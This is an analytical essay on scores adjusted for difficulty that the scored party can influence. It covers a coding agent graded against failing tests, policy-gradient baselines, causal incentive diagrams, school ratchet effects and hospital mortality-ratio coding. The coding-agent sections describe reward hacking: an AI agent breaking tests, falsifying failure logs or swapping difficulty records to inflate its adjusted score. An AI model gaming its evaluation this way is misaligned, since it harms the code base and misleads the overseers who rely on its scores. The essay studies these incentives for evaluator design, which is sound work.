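Sabotage takes effort, which limits how much of it is worthwhile. Harris and colleagues use the common assumption that the burden grows with the square of the effort. If breaking d tests is as burdensome to the agent as losing d²/8 points, its net gain at an allowance of 1 is 0.5d − d²/8. This is largest at d = 2, where the agent is half a point better off than if it broke nothing. At an allowance of 0.75, the agent breaks only one test. At 0.5 it breaks none, and with no adjustment it repairs two.

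*Gaming Helps!* instead assumes that each additional unit of a given change takes the same effort and that the agent has a fixed amount of effort to spend. The agent then puts all of it into the change that earns the most points per unit of effort. If editing the log and breaking a test take equal effort, the agent edits the log, because a false failure earns 1 point and a real one earns half a point. An evaluator who makes the log tamper-proof without changing the allowance may therefore cause real damage, because breaking tests becomes the agent's best option. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) makes the general point that predicting the effect of a decision rule requires a model of how hard each change is for people, as well as a causal model. Even a rule that uses only features with no effect on the outcome can lead people to improve, if the easiest way to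 change those features is to change something that does affect the outcome.

The agent also has to consider the risk of getting caught. If an auditor has a 1% chance of noticing each false failure and deducts 50 points for each one it notices, the expected penalty is half a point. A false failure adds 1 point, so the agent still gains by falsifying. The auditor would have to double either the chance or the penalty to cancel that gain. An expected penalty of half a point is enough to deter real damage, which gains the agent only half a point per broken test, but the auditor would have to distinguish sabotage from honest mistakes or penalize both.

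### A condition that leaves incentives alone

An adjustment leaves the agent's incentives unchanged if the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If the evaluator takes 60 points off the score whatever the agent does, the action that was best before is still best. An expected score based on the number of failing tests at hand-over meets this condition.

The condition has a short proof in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by trial and error. A system in state s takes action a with probability $\pi_a$, which depends on the system's adjustable parameters, θ. Policy-gradient methods change θ so that actions with high rewards become more likely. To make learning less noisy, they usually subtract a baseline B(s) from the reward, such as the system's expected reward in that state. This adjusts for difficulty. The baseline is low in a messy repository, so a mediocre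 result there can count as a success.

Each update multiplies the reward minus the baseline by $\nabla \log \pi_a$, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. On average, the baseline contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_a\, B(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_a = B(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_a = B(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the fact that a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. It also moves B(s) outside the sum, because B(s) is the same for every action. The action probabilities add up to 1 for any θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the proof in these steps and concludes that the baseline affects the noise in the gradient estimate but should not affect what the agent optimizes.

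Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, point out where the proof fails if the baseline depends on the action. B(s, a) can't move outside the sum. What remains is

$$\sum_a B(s,a)\, \nabla \pi_a = \nabla \sum_a \pi_a\, B(s,a)$$

which is the direction in which the average baseline rises (for a baseline that doesn't itself depend on θ). Because training subtracts this term, it pushes the system towards actions that lower its own expected score. Thomas and Brunskill show that a method can still use such a baseline without bias, but only if it adds the baseline back in the right place.

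In the coding example, let p be the probability that the agent breaks two tests. Quality averages 59 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, so the average score is 60 − p, and training lowers p. Subtracting a fixed expected score of 60 gives −p, so training still lowers p. But if the expected score is based on the tests failing at scoring time, it is 58 after the breakage and 60 otherwise. The adjusted score then averages +p, and training raises p.

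*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a baseline may even be random, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. It also extends the result to baselines that depend on later states, but the proof above doesn't cover later states that the action affects, such as the number of tests failing at scoring time. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that fitting a baseline to a batch of results and then using it on the same batch biases the gradient.

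When an agent works through several tickets, its work on the second cannot affect which tests were failing when that ticket began, but it may have broken those tests while working on the first. Policy-gradient methods handle this by crediting each action with the unadjusted rewards that follow it and subtracting only the baseline for the state in which the agent took that action. An evaluator who adds up the adjusted scores of all the tickets rewards the agent for making the later ones harder.

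Dividing a score by the expected score needs more care than subtracting the expected score from it. Dividing by a fixed expected score doesn't change which action is best on a given ticket, but one more point of quality adds 1/40 to the ratio where the expected score is 40 and only 1/80 where it is 80. An agent with limited time would favour the first kind of ticket. An agent that can swap tickets' difficulty records can also raise its average ratio without changing the average expected score. For example, if it scores 80 and 40 on two tickets whose expected scores are also 80 and 40, both ratios are 1. Swapping the records changes the ratios to 2 and 0.5, which raises their average to 1.25, while the average difference stays at zero.

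*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example. A coin flip decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can invert the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory. But inverting it lets the agent earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

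### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Evaluators can also check for a bad incentive without knowing any of the numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with one node for the agent's decision and another for its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can change its utility by way of X. Formally, for every optimal policy π* and some decision d,

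$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D]$$

Here $pa^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have under decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

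When the evaluator adjusts for failing tests at scoring time, two paths run through those tests:

- agent's work → failing tests at scoring → ticket quality → adjusted score
- agent's work → failing tests at scoring → expected score → adjusted score

The evaluator should keep the path through ticket quality, because it gives the agent a good reason to keep the tests passing. The path through the expected score is a problem because it lets the agent gain by changing that score. The evaluator can remove this path by basing the expected score on the number of tests failing at hand-over, which the agent's work doesn't affect.

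Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Its posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system might learn to show posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users may be easier to predict. They propose rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. The system is then no longer rewarded for changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for finding posts the user likes. This requires the model to reflect the user's original opinions without the effect of posts the user read earlier. An evaluator's expected score has the same weakness if the evaluator fits it to results that the agent has already influenced.

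The coding agent would still benefit if its repositories arrived with more failing tests. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has value of control if the agent would gain from setting it, whether or not it can. A companion paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), argues that an earlier definition overstated agents' incentives because it included changes that an agent cannot make. But what an agent can change depends on security, so if the saved copy of the repository turns out to be writable, the agent has an incentive to break tests in it.

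The diagrams show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. An allowance of 0.25, which penalizes damage, has the same diagram as an allowance of 1, which rewards it. The evaluator must also know which arrows to include. Someone who doesn't realize that the agent can edit the test runner's settings will leave out that path.

### Bias, selection and manipulation

An agent may break tests out of carelessness, and the evaluator then overrates it. This is passive bias, because the score doesn't affect what the agent does.

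Selection can make the damage more common even if no agent responds to the score. Suppose three equally skilled agents break zero, two and four more tests than the reference agents. Their true effects on quality are 0, −1 and −2, and their adjusted scores are 0, +1 and +2. A company that renews the contract of the top scorer keeps the agent that does the most harm. Similarly, training on the adjusted score makes whatever actions happened to precede a high score more frequent, even if the agent doesn't know that an adjustment exists.

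Armstrong and colleagues show this kind of learning in a small simulation. An agent moves around a grid of 12 squares and can collect either money or a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 points if the agent's proper career is banking, and the stethoscope is worth 1 if it is medicine. The agent finds out which career is right by visiting a parent, and until it does, the scoring rule treats the two as equally likely. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor". The agent learned to go straight for the money without asking, for a nominal 4.9 points. Scored by the answer either parent would have given, it earned −0.1. A second agent, whose scoring rule used the mother's answer whether or not the agent asked for it, learned to fetch the stethoscope and earned 0.9. Both agents used a simple trial-and-error algorithm, which shows that a system doesn't need to be sophisticated to exploit a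 scoring rule, though a toy example can't show how often larger systems do so.

Deliberate manipulation means changing a feature or a record to get a better score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses*, mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to questions from a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Keeping the formula secret may stop some deliberate manipulation but does nothing about passive bias or selection.

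### The ratchet effect

In the Soviet Union, a factory that met or exceeded its planned output got a higher target in subsequent years, which gave its manager a reason to hold back (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models the manager as weighing the reward for good results now against the more ambitious targets that would follow.

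Past performance is an affected feature in such a scheme. Planners use it as evidence of what a factory can produce, just as an evaluator uses failing tests as evidence about a repository. A factory that produces less than it could makes its task look harder than it is.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments where firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The effects almost disappeared when the researchers introduced competition in the labour market.

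In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, Macartney (2015) looked for the ratchet effect in North Carolina's schools. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if their pupils' test scores exceeded a target. The target depended on the same pupils' earlier scores, to give schools with weaker pupils a fair chance.

In a simplified version of the scheme, the target is α times the pupils' previous score. Each extra point this year raises next year's target by α points. It also raises next year's score by γ points, because some of the learning lasts, so the margin over the target changes by γ − α. The three cases of the allowance apply here too, with a low previous score as the difficulty, γ as its true effect on the score and α as the allowance. If α is larger than γ, a good year makes the next bonus harder to earn. Macartney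 believes α was larger than γ in North Carolina, based partly on the study's results.

The test of this theory compares schools that run from kindergarten to grade five (K-5) with schools that run to grade eight (K-8). High grade-five scores raise a K-8 school's own targets for grade six, but in a K-5 school they raise only the targets of the middle school that the pupils attend next. If schools respond to this, grade-five scores should improve more in K-5 schools than in K-8 schools after the reform. The gap should be smaller in grade four, because high grade-four scores still raise a K-5 school's own target for grade five.

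Macartney used test scores from about 849 K-5 schools and 97 K-8 schools between 1994 and 2005. Comparing each school type's scores before and after the reform removes lasting differences between the two types, which matters because most K-8 schools were rural. Comparing grade five with grade four also removes any trend that affected both grades of one school type equally. The table shows the average rise in scores after the reform, in points on the state's test scale, adjusted for pupil, teacher and school characteristics.

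| | Grade five | Grade four | Grade five minus grade four |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-5 schools | 8.77 | 7.52 | 1.25 |
| K-8 schools | 7.31 | 7.05 | 0.26 |
| K-5 minus K-8 | 1.46 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The final estimate is 0.99 points (standard error 0.44), or 5.9% of a standard deviation in grade-five scores. Without the adjustments, it is 0.80 points, or 4.7%. For comparison, Macartney cites research in which teachers account for 8% to 15% of a standard deviation in test scores. The estimate is larger, 1.43 to 1.66 points, among schools that covered the same grades throughout the period. The estimates were smaller when Macartney pretended that the reform had happened in a later year.

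The comparison between K-5 schools and schools that run to grade six is less convincing. The estimate is 0.95 points with full adjustments, but without any it is 0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate also loses statistical significance among schools that kept the same grades, though only 36 of those schools ran to grade six.

Macartney infers effort from test scores, so principals could have produced a similar pattern by moving their best teachers to the higher grades. The paper reports signs that some did, but teachers who had stayed in the same grade accounted for about half of the effect. Scores in K-8 schools also rose a lot after the reform, so the evidence suggests that these schools improved less than they could have, not that they made their pupils worse.

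*Teacher Performance and Accountability Incentives* (Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic, 2018), a later study of the same state, found that individual teachers added more to their pupils' scores when the incentives became stronger. This makes it more plausible that effort explains part of the earlier result. Macartney proposes lowering α until it equals γ. This would remove the penalty for a good year but might weaken the current year's incentive, because the target becomes easier to reach.

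### Whether norms and audits prevent it

Most professionals might refuse to harm a patient, a pupil or a code base for a better score. To include this reluctance in the linear model, suppose the agent values each point of real quality as much as v points of adjusted score, on top of its pay. Breaking a test is then worth λ − b − vb points of adjusted score to the agent. With an allowance of 1, this is zero when v = 1, so an agent that cares more about the work than about the score won't break tests. With an allowance of 2, v would have to exceed 3 to deter the agent. False log entries don't harm the code, so only honesty or fear of getting caught would discourage them.

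The North Carolina results fit a moderate version of this objection. Teachers presumably care about their pupils, and the measured distortion was a few percent of a standard deviation. But it occurred despite their professional norms, in a scheme they could game by holding back, without lying or doing visible harm. It would be unwise to expect norms to work as well for an AI agent trained on the adjusted score, because the training would reward it for breaking tests.

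Audits work best against false records. An auditor can compare a diagnosis code with the patient's chart, or rerun a test suite with the original settings. It is much harder to prove that a teacher could have taught a better lesson. Real damage to a repository falls between these cases. An auditor can count the tests an agent broke, but only by finding out how many were already failing at hand-over. An evaluator who has that number can use it as the difficulty feature instead.

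## Hospital death rates adjusted for severity that hospitals affect

Evaluators often judge an intensive care unit by its standardized mortality ratio, which divides the unit's actual deaths by the number a severity score predicts. In the Netherlands, a unit counts as a potential outlier for the year if its ratio exceeds a control limit (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026, *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*). Some of these severity scores use measurements that staff take after treatment has begun, so a unit can affect how many deaths the score predicts, much as the coding agent affects the number of failing tests at scoring time.

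### The worst values of the first 24 hours

APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a widely used score from 1985, predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital from 12 physiological measurements, such as blood acidity and level of consciousness, along with the patient's chronic illnesses and reason for admission. For each measurement, it uses the worst value from the patient's first 24 hours in the unit.

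Poor early treatment can therefore raise the number of predicted deaths. Suppose a patient arrives with low blood pressure. If the staff correct it within the hour, the worst reading is probably the one at arrival. If they take six hours and the pressure keeps falling, the score uses a lower reading and predicts a higher risk of death, so the adjustment makes allowance for the unit's own delay. An evaluator would make the same mistake with the coding agent by using the highest number of failing tests during its first day to measure difficulty.

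Ho, Dobb and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of admission and worst 24-hour Acute Physiology and Chronic Health*, scored every patient twice to see how much the choice of values matters. They used 11,107 admissions to the intensive care unit of Royal Perth Hospital in Australia from 1993 to 2003, excluding heart surgery patients. The last row of the table gives the discrimination, which is the chance that the score assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

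| | Values at admission | Worst values in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| Predicted hospital mortality | 15.5% | 19.3% |
| Actual hospital mortality | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Standardized mortality ratio | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 1.00 to 1.10 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 83.8% | 84.6% |

These percentages imply about 1,810 deaths, against about 1,720 predicted from the admission values and 2,140 from the worst values. The unit therefore looks 5% worse than predicted when the admission values are used and 16% better when the worst values are used.

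That gap doesn't measure any harm the unit did, because the worst of a day's readings is at least as bad as the first even if the care is perfect. Ho and colleagues also put both sets of values into the published APACHE II equation, which its developers had fitted to worst values, so the milder admission values were bound to give lower predictions. If someone had refitted the equation to admission values, the Perth unit's ratio might have been well below 1.05. Ho and colleagues count it as an advantage that predictions from admission values came closer to the actual number of deaths, but a ratio near 1 is reassuring only if one already knows that the unit is average.

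The choice of values affects a comparison of units if patients deteriorate more on the first day in some units than in others. Suppose two units receive identical patients, and 16% die in each. In the first unit, the worst values predict 18% mortality. In the second, more patients deteriorate on the first day, so the worst values predict 20%. The ratios of actual to predicted mortality are 0.89 and 0.80, so the second unit wrongly looks better. A study of one unit can't show how often this happens.

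The Perth study does show that the evaluator loses little by using admission values instead of worst values. Discrimination fell by less than one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant. Collecting admission values also took staff about 5 minutes per patient, compared with 20 minutes for worst values. But the Perth unit required its doctors to record all 12 measurements at admission, and many units don't. Researchers developing the later APACHE III score found that worst values were missing less often than admission values and explained more of the variation in deaths.

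### Where staff stabilize the patient

A measurement taken when a patient arrives in intensive care is a prior feature if the evaluator is judging the intensive care unit, but an affected feature if the evaluator is judging the whole hospital, because the emergency department may already have been treating the patient for hours.

Some hospitals stabilize a patient with septic shock (a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection) in the emergency department, while others send the patient straight to intensive care. Candel, Raven and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of treatment and clinical course during Emergency Department stay*, point out that the APACHE IV score uses only readings from intensive care. A hospital that stabilizes patients earlier therefore has fewer predicted deaths, so its ratio of actual to predicted deaths will look worse even if its care is equally good.

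Candel and colleagues tested how much the earlier readings matter, using 1,398 patients at two Dutch hospitals that stabilized patients in the emergency department. They recalculated each score from the most abnormal values from emergency department arrival through the first 24 hours in intensive care. Predicted mortality rose by at least 5 percentage points for 320 patients and fell by at least that much for only one. With the same 188 actual deaths, the standardized mortality ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.55. Discrimination was 0.91 with either window, so it did not reveal the change in the hospitals' apparent performance.

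Tunnell, Millar and Smith, in *The effect of lead time bias on severity of illness scoring*, had found a similar change in a pilot study of 76 patients. Adding data from before intensive care lowered the ratio from 0.99 to 0.79 with APACHE II and from 0.75 to 0.64 with another score, SAPS II. Neither change was statistically significant in such a small sample.

Part of the fall in both studies again comes from the longer window itself, which gives more chances to record an abnormal value. Candel and colleagues also kept the shorter window's equation. Since both of their hospitals stabilized patients early, the study can't show how much the ratios of differently organized hospitals would change relative to each other. It does suggest that the error could be large enough to matter when hospitals differ by about 10%.

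The longer window makes it less important where the hospital stabilizes a patient, but it includes the first day of intensive care, so slow treatment there can still raise the predicted deaths. Using only the first readings in the emergency department would avoid both problems, but only if staff took them. In the Dutch data, the emergency department's reading of consciousness level was missing for 962 of the 1,398 patients. The APACHE IV rules treat a missing value as normal, so a hospital that took few readings would appear to receive healthier patients.

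### Oxygen settings in a score for newborns

The Clinical Risk Index for Babies (CRIB), a score for very premature infants, originally used a treatment decision, how much oxygen to give, as a sign of illness. *Total Plasma Protein in Very Preterm Babies* lists the score's six items. Three of them, birth weight, length of pregnancy and malformations, are outside the neonatal unit's control. The other three are a measure of acid in the blood and the lowest and highest concentrations of oxygen the baby needed, all from the first 12 hours after birth.

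Babies with weak lungs need more oxygen, so the oxygen setting helps predict which babies will die. But the staff choose the setting, and how much oxygen a baby needs also depends on how well they have treated the baby so far. If two units receive equally ill babies and one gives more oxygen than necessary, that unit's babies look sicker.

In *CRIB II*, Parry, Tucker and Tarnow-Mordi (2003) revised the score to avoid what they call early treatment bias. They developed the new version with data from infants admitted to neonatal intensive care across the UK in 1998 and 1999. CRIB II leaves out oxygen and takes the blood measurement at admission. It also uses the baby's sex, birth weight, length of pregnancy and temperature at admission. Temperature still depends partly on the staff, because a baby can get cold in the delivery room or on the way to the unit.

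The revision may have made the score worse at predicting deaths. *Comparing different scoring systems for predicting mortality risk in preterm infants*, which pools 19 articles on eight scores, ranks the original CRIB first, with 0.980 on a ranking scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.525 for CRIB II. The paper concludes that CRIB may be the most suitable score for predicting death. That is useful to a doctor who wants to know how much danger a baby is in. Whether the danger comes from the baby's lungs or from the first 12 hours of care doesn't matter for that purpose, but it matters a great deal when comparing neonatal units.

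### Complications recorded as prior illness

Hospital billing records list each patient's diagnoses. If the diagnoses are undated, an evaluator can't tell whether a patient arrived with kidney failure or developed it in hospital.

Suppose two hospitals each admit 1,000 similar patients, of whom 20 arrive with kidney failure. The risk of death is 29% with kidney failure and 4% without it. Through poor care, hospital A causes another 40 cases, which lead to ten more deaths:

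| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who arrive with kidney failure | 20 | 20 |
| Patients who develop it in hospital | 40 | 0 |
| Actual deaths | 55 | 45 |
| Expected deaths, counting all kidney failure | 55 | 45 |
| Ratio, counting all kidney failure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected deaths, counting only kidney failure on arrival | 45 | 45 |
| Ratio, counting only kidney failure on arrival | 1.22 | 1.00 |

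The allowance here equals the real danger of kidney failure, so hospital A's ratio doesn't improve when it harms patients, but the comparison doesn't reflect the ten deaths. With a larger allowance, hospital A would have the better ratio.

A present-on-admission flag addresses this problem by marking whether the patient already had the diagnosis on arrival. California hospitals recorded these flags before hospitals in most other states, so researchers could rate the same hospitals with and without them. *Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data* (2006) did this for 648,866 admissions from 1998 to 2000, covering heart attacks, strokes and five kinds of operation or procedure.

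Of the hospitals rated as poor performers on heart bypass surgery by the model with flags, 40% were not rated that way by the model without flags, which counted every diagnosis. Conversely, half of those rated as poor performers by the model without flags were not rated that way by the model with flags. For heart attacks, the corresponding figures were 33% and 36%. A hospital with few complications can get a worse rating from a model without flags because its competitors get credit for their complications.

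The flags had only a minor effect for strokes and two of the vascular operations. One of these operations was surgery on the carotid arteries in the neck, but half of the hospitals labeled low performers without the flags lost that label when the flags were added. Probably very few hospitals had the label, so the percentages in this study may sometimes describe only a handful of hospitals.

*Impact of the Present-On-Admission Indicator on Hospital Quality Measurement* (Glance, Osler and colleagues, 2008) found even bigger changes in a larger comparison, which covered 2.07 million California admissions. It used a US government agency's software to rate hospitals by their adjusted death rates, once counting all diagnoses and once counting only conditions flagged as present on admission. Of the hospitals rated high-quality using all diagnoses, between 27% (for strokes) and 94% (for heart bypass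 surgery) dropped to intermediate or low quality using only the flagged conditions. Of the hospitals rated low-quality using only the flagged conditions, between 25% (for heart failure) and 76% (for unblocking coronary arteries) were rated intermediate using all diagnoses.

Labels exaggerate small changes, since a hospital just above a threshold can lose its rating when its death rate hardly moves. Dalton, Glance and colleagues (2013) compared the ratios themselves in *Impact of Present-on-admission Indicators on Risk-adjusted Hospital Mortality Measurement*, using 24 million California hospital stays from 2004 to 2009. The ratio without timing information was within 20% of the ratio with it for 89% of hospitals, short of the 95% they had set beforehand as acceptable agreement. So the choice of model makes a moderate difference to most hospitals and a large one to about one in nine.

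The model that ignored timing predicted deaths better, with a discrimination of 0.981 compared with 0.958. This is unsurprising, because a cardiac arrest on the ward strongly predicts death. Dalton and colleagues still recommend the model restricted to prior conditions and earlier procedures. Choosing a model by accuracy alone would have excused hospitals for complications that occurred during the stay.

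Flags can also improve predictions when the alternative is to discard every suspicious diagnosis. CMS's death-rate models for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, left out certain diagnoses from the current hospital stay because they might have been complications. In *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models*, Krumholz, Coppi and colleagues (2019) used flags to restore the excluded diagnoses that patients already had on arrival. For heart attacks, this raised the model's discrimination from 0.720 to 0.768. Separating old diagnoses from current ones, and using individual diagnosis codes instead of broad groups, raised it to 0.826.

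The full set of changes also made hospitals easier to tell apart. For pneumonia, the number of hospitals with death rates significantly worse than the national rate rose from 185 to 308, and the number with significantly better rates rose from 192 to 492. Krumholz and colleagues didn't test whether the newly identified hospitals really were better or worse. They warn that using individual codes could magnify unimportant differences in how hospitals record the same illness.

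### How accurate the flags are

The hospital under evaluation fills in the flags itself, so it can mark a complication as prior illness.

*The accuracy of present-on-admission reporting in administrative data* (Goldman, Chu and colleagues, 2011) checked 1,059 records from 48 California hospitals. Reviewers read the medical records without knowing what the hospitals had reported and decided which diagnoses the patients had on arrival. They agreed with the hospital in 74.3% of records. In 13.7%, the hospital had wrongly reported a diagnosis as present on admission, and in 11.9% it had failed to report one that was.

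The error rate across all diagnoses may be lower, because Goldman and colleagues chose diagnoses that strongly predict death and could plausibly be either prior illnesses or complications. These diagnoses are hard to classify, but they also change a hospital's ratio the most.

The errors would mainly make the comparison less precise if every hospital made the same ones, but for-profit hospitals had about twice the odds of wrongly marking a diagnosis as prior illness, which raises their expected deaths. Teaching hospitals had about 2.6 times the odds of the opposite error, which lowers theirs. The ratio is biased whether a hospital exaggerated on purpose or just had careless clerks, and this kind of audit can't distinguish the two.

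These errors also weaken the earlier California comparisons. A hospital that changed category when the researchers used flags may have changed partly because its flags were wrong. *Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data* calls for more validation before anyone bases public ratings on the flags. Years later, Krumholz and colleagues still found few recent studies of the flags' accuracy, and their results conflicted. Still, imperfect flags are probably better than none, since a model without them treats every complication as prior illness.

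### Palliative coding in England and Canada

Patients who receive palliative care, which aims at comfort more than cure, often die no matter how good the hospital is, so evaluators try not to count their deaths against it. Hospital mortality ratios have traditionally excluded these patients, as Downar, Sibbald and Lazar note in *Ethical considerations for classifying patients as 'palliative'*. Evaluators can also include them and assign them a high predicted risk. Either method gives the hospital a reason to label more patients as palliative.

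For example, suppose a hospital has 120 deaths where the model predicts 100, a ratio of 1.20. It relabels 20 of the patients who died as palliative, each of whom had a predicted risk of 30%. If the evaluator excludes them, actual deaths fall by 20 and expected deaths by only 6, so the ratio falls to 100/94, or 1.06. If the evaluator raises their predicted risk to 80% instead, expected deaths rise by 10 and the ratio falls to 120/110, or 1.09.

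In 2008, palliative coding rose suddenly at three hospital trusts in the English West Midlands. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported in June 2011 on evidence that the statistician Brian Jarman gave to the public inquiry into one of them, Mid Staffordshire. Between the first and third quarters of 2008, the share of patients (presumably those who died) with a palliative code rose to about 30% at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at George Eliot and 78% at Walsall. Jarman said that this could only have happened if the trusts had "suddenly" become "terminal care hospitals overnight".

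Jarman believed the trusts had made a concerted effort to remove deaths from their ratios. The coding rules had changed a year before the increase to let hospitals classify patients with incurable conditions as palliative. He asked why, if the new rules explained the increase, these trusts had waited a year, and why the increase had coincided with the start of an official investigation at Mid Staffordshire.

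The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove intent. Hospitals can be slow to adopt new rules, and an investigation may prompt managers to look for real errors in their records. Jarman had helped found the research unit behind the ratios, so he wasn't a neutral observer. The regional health authority declined to tell HSJ whether it had encouraged the coding changes. Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox report in *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010* that the inquiry made no formal finding about the intentions behind the changes.

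Chong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Canada, where the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) began publishing large hospitals' ratios in November 2007. They analysed 12.6 million hospital discharges from every province except Quebec. Between 2004–06 and 2008–10, the national ratio fell by 8.55 points (100 is the expected level). Over the same period, the ratio of the actual number of patients with palliative care as the main diagnosis to the number predicted from earlier coding practice rose by about 49 points.

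CIHI excludes patients whose main diagnosis is palliative care. Chong and colleagues put those patients back, using several assumptions about their risk of death, to find out how much the exclusion affected the trend. The ratio then fell by at most 6.35 points, and under one assumption it rose by 2.30. They conclude that palliative coding accounts for at least a quarter of the original fall, but warn that the recalculated ratios aren't strictly comparable with the published ones.

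It is less clear how much of the increase in palliative coding was a response to publication. CIHI had issued new coding guidelines in 2006, just before it announced its plan to publish, and palliative services may also have been growing. Hospitals without published ratios offer a partial check. The following table gives the share of all patients with any palliative diagnosis:

| | 2004–06 | 2008–10 | Rise in percentage points |
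|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with published ratios | 1.67% | 3.40% | 1.73 |
| Other hospitals | 1.78% | 3.18% | 1.40 |

Most of the rise also happened in hospitals that had no published ratio. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, publication explains only 0.33 of the 1.73 points. This comparison is rough because the researchers had to guess from patient numbers which hospitals had published ratios, and large hospitals may differ from small ones in other ways.

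A few hospitals may also have changed much more than the average. In the final year, six of the 84 hospitals in the published group had ratios at least 10 points worse when the calculation included palliative patients. These six used the palliative label about three and a half times as often as the model predicted, compared with 1.4 times for the other hospitals. Some may simply have had large palliative wards.

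One way to remove the incentive is to count palliative patients like all other patients. England's Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator does this, and also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge, so a hospital can't improve its figure by sending dying patients home. But a hospital with a large palliative ward will have more deaths than the model predicts, even if its care is no worse than elsewhere.

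Hospitals can also affect features other than palliative status. CIHI's *Hospital Deaths (HSMR)* lists length of stay and recorded chronic illnesses among the features in its model. A complication can lengthen a patient's stay, and staff decide when to discharge patients. A model that associates long stays with a higher risk of death may therefore adjust for complications even if it leaves out their diagnosis codes.

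### When fuller coding is more accurate coding

Hospital managers can reply that they were only correcting incomplete records. If a hospital fails to record its patients' diabetes and heart disease, the model will predict too few deaths and the hospital will look unfairly bad. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, investigated an English trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. They list inadequate clinical coding among the known reasons a model may predict too few deaths. They also recommend plotting actual and expected deaths separately, because a 16% fall in expected deaths can raise the ratio by that much without any extra deaths.

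The California audit also supports this reply, since teaching hospitals often failed to get credit for illnesses their patients had. It would be perverse to discourage such a hospital from correcting its flags. Chong and colleagues also accept that some of the extra palliative codes in Canada may have been correct and useful.

Even accurate entries can make a ratio misleading. Suppose hospitals used to record diabetes only when it was causing trouble, and patients with a recorded diagnosis died 2 percentage points more often than others. If one hospital starts recording every case, its expected deaths rise by two for every 100 mild cases it adds. Its ratio falls, even though those patients are no more likely to die than before.

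The evaluator could solve this by refitting the model once all hospitals record diabetes the same way. Until then, the hospital with the most thorough records has an advantage. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to check charts for missing entries, not just false ones, at every hospital, including those with good ratios.

### Orders to limit treatment

An order not to resuscitate, or to stop treatment aimed at recovery, is harder to classify than an oxygen setting or a diagnosis code. It may reflect a wish the patient formed years earlier, but it may also follow a day of poor care that left the patient with little hope, or depend on whether a doctor raised the subject with the family.

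In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) examined 136,236 US admissions from 2014 and 2015. Their severity score, APACHE IVa, does not include limits on treatment. The table groups patients by the most restrictive order limiting treatment that staff recorded in the first 24 hours. It excludes 5,363 patients with no record of whether they had such an order.

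| Most restrictive order | Admissions | Predicted mortality | Actual mortality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 117,377 | 10.5% | 6.5% | 0.62 |
| Limits on resuscitation | 11,929 | 22.3% | 26.1% | 1.17 |
| Partial withdrawal of treatment | 689 | 26.2% | 31.9% | 1.22 |
| Comfort care only | 878 | 39.6% | 74.1% | 1.87 |

A unit with many treatment limits will therefore tend to look bad under the standard score. Among the 162 units with at least 100 admissions, the share of patients with a limit ranged from 0 to 27.5%. The fifth of units with the highest shares recorded limits 3.58 times as often as the fifth with the lowest. The ratio was still 2.89 after Nyambod and colleagues weighted the admissions to make the two groups alike on 12 characteristics, such as age, cancer and severity score.

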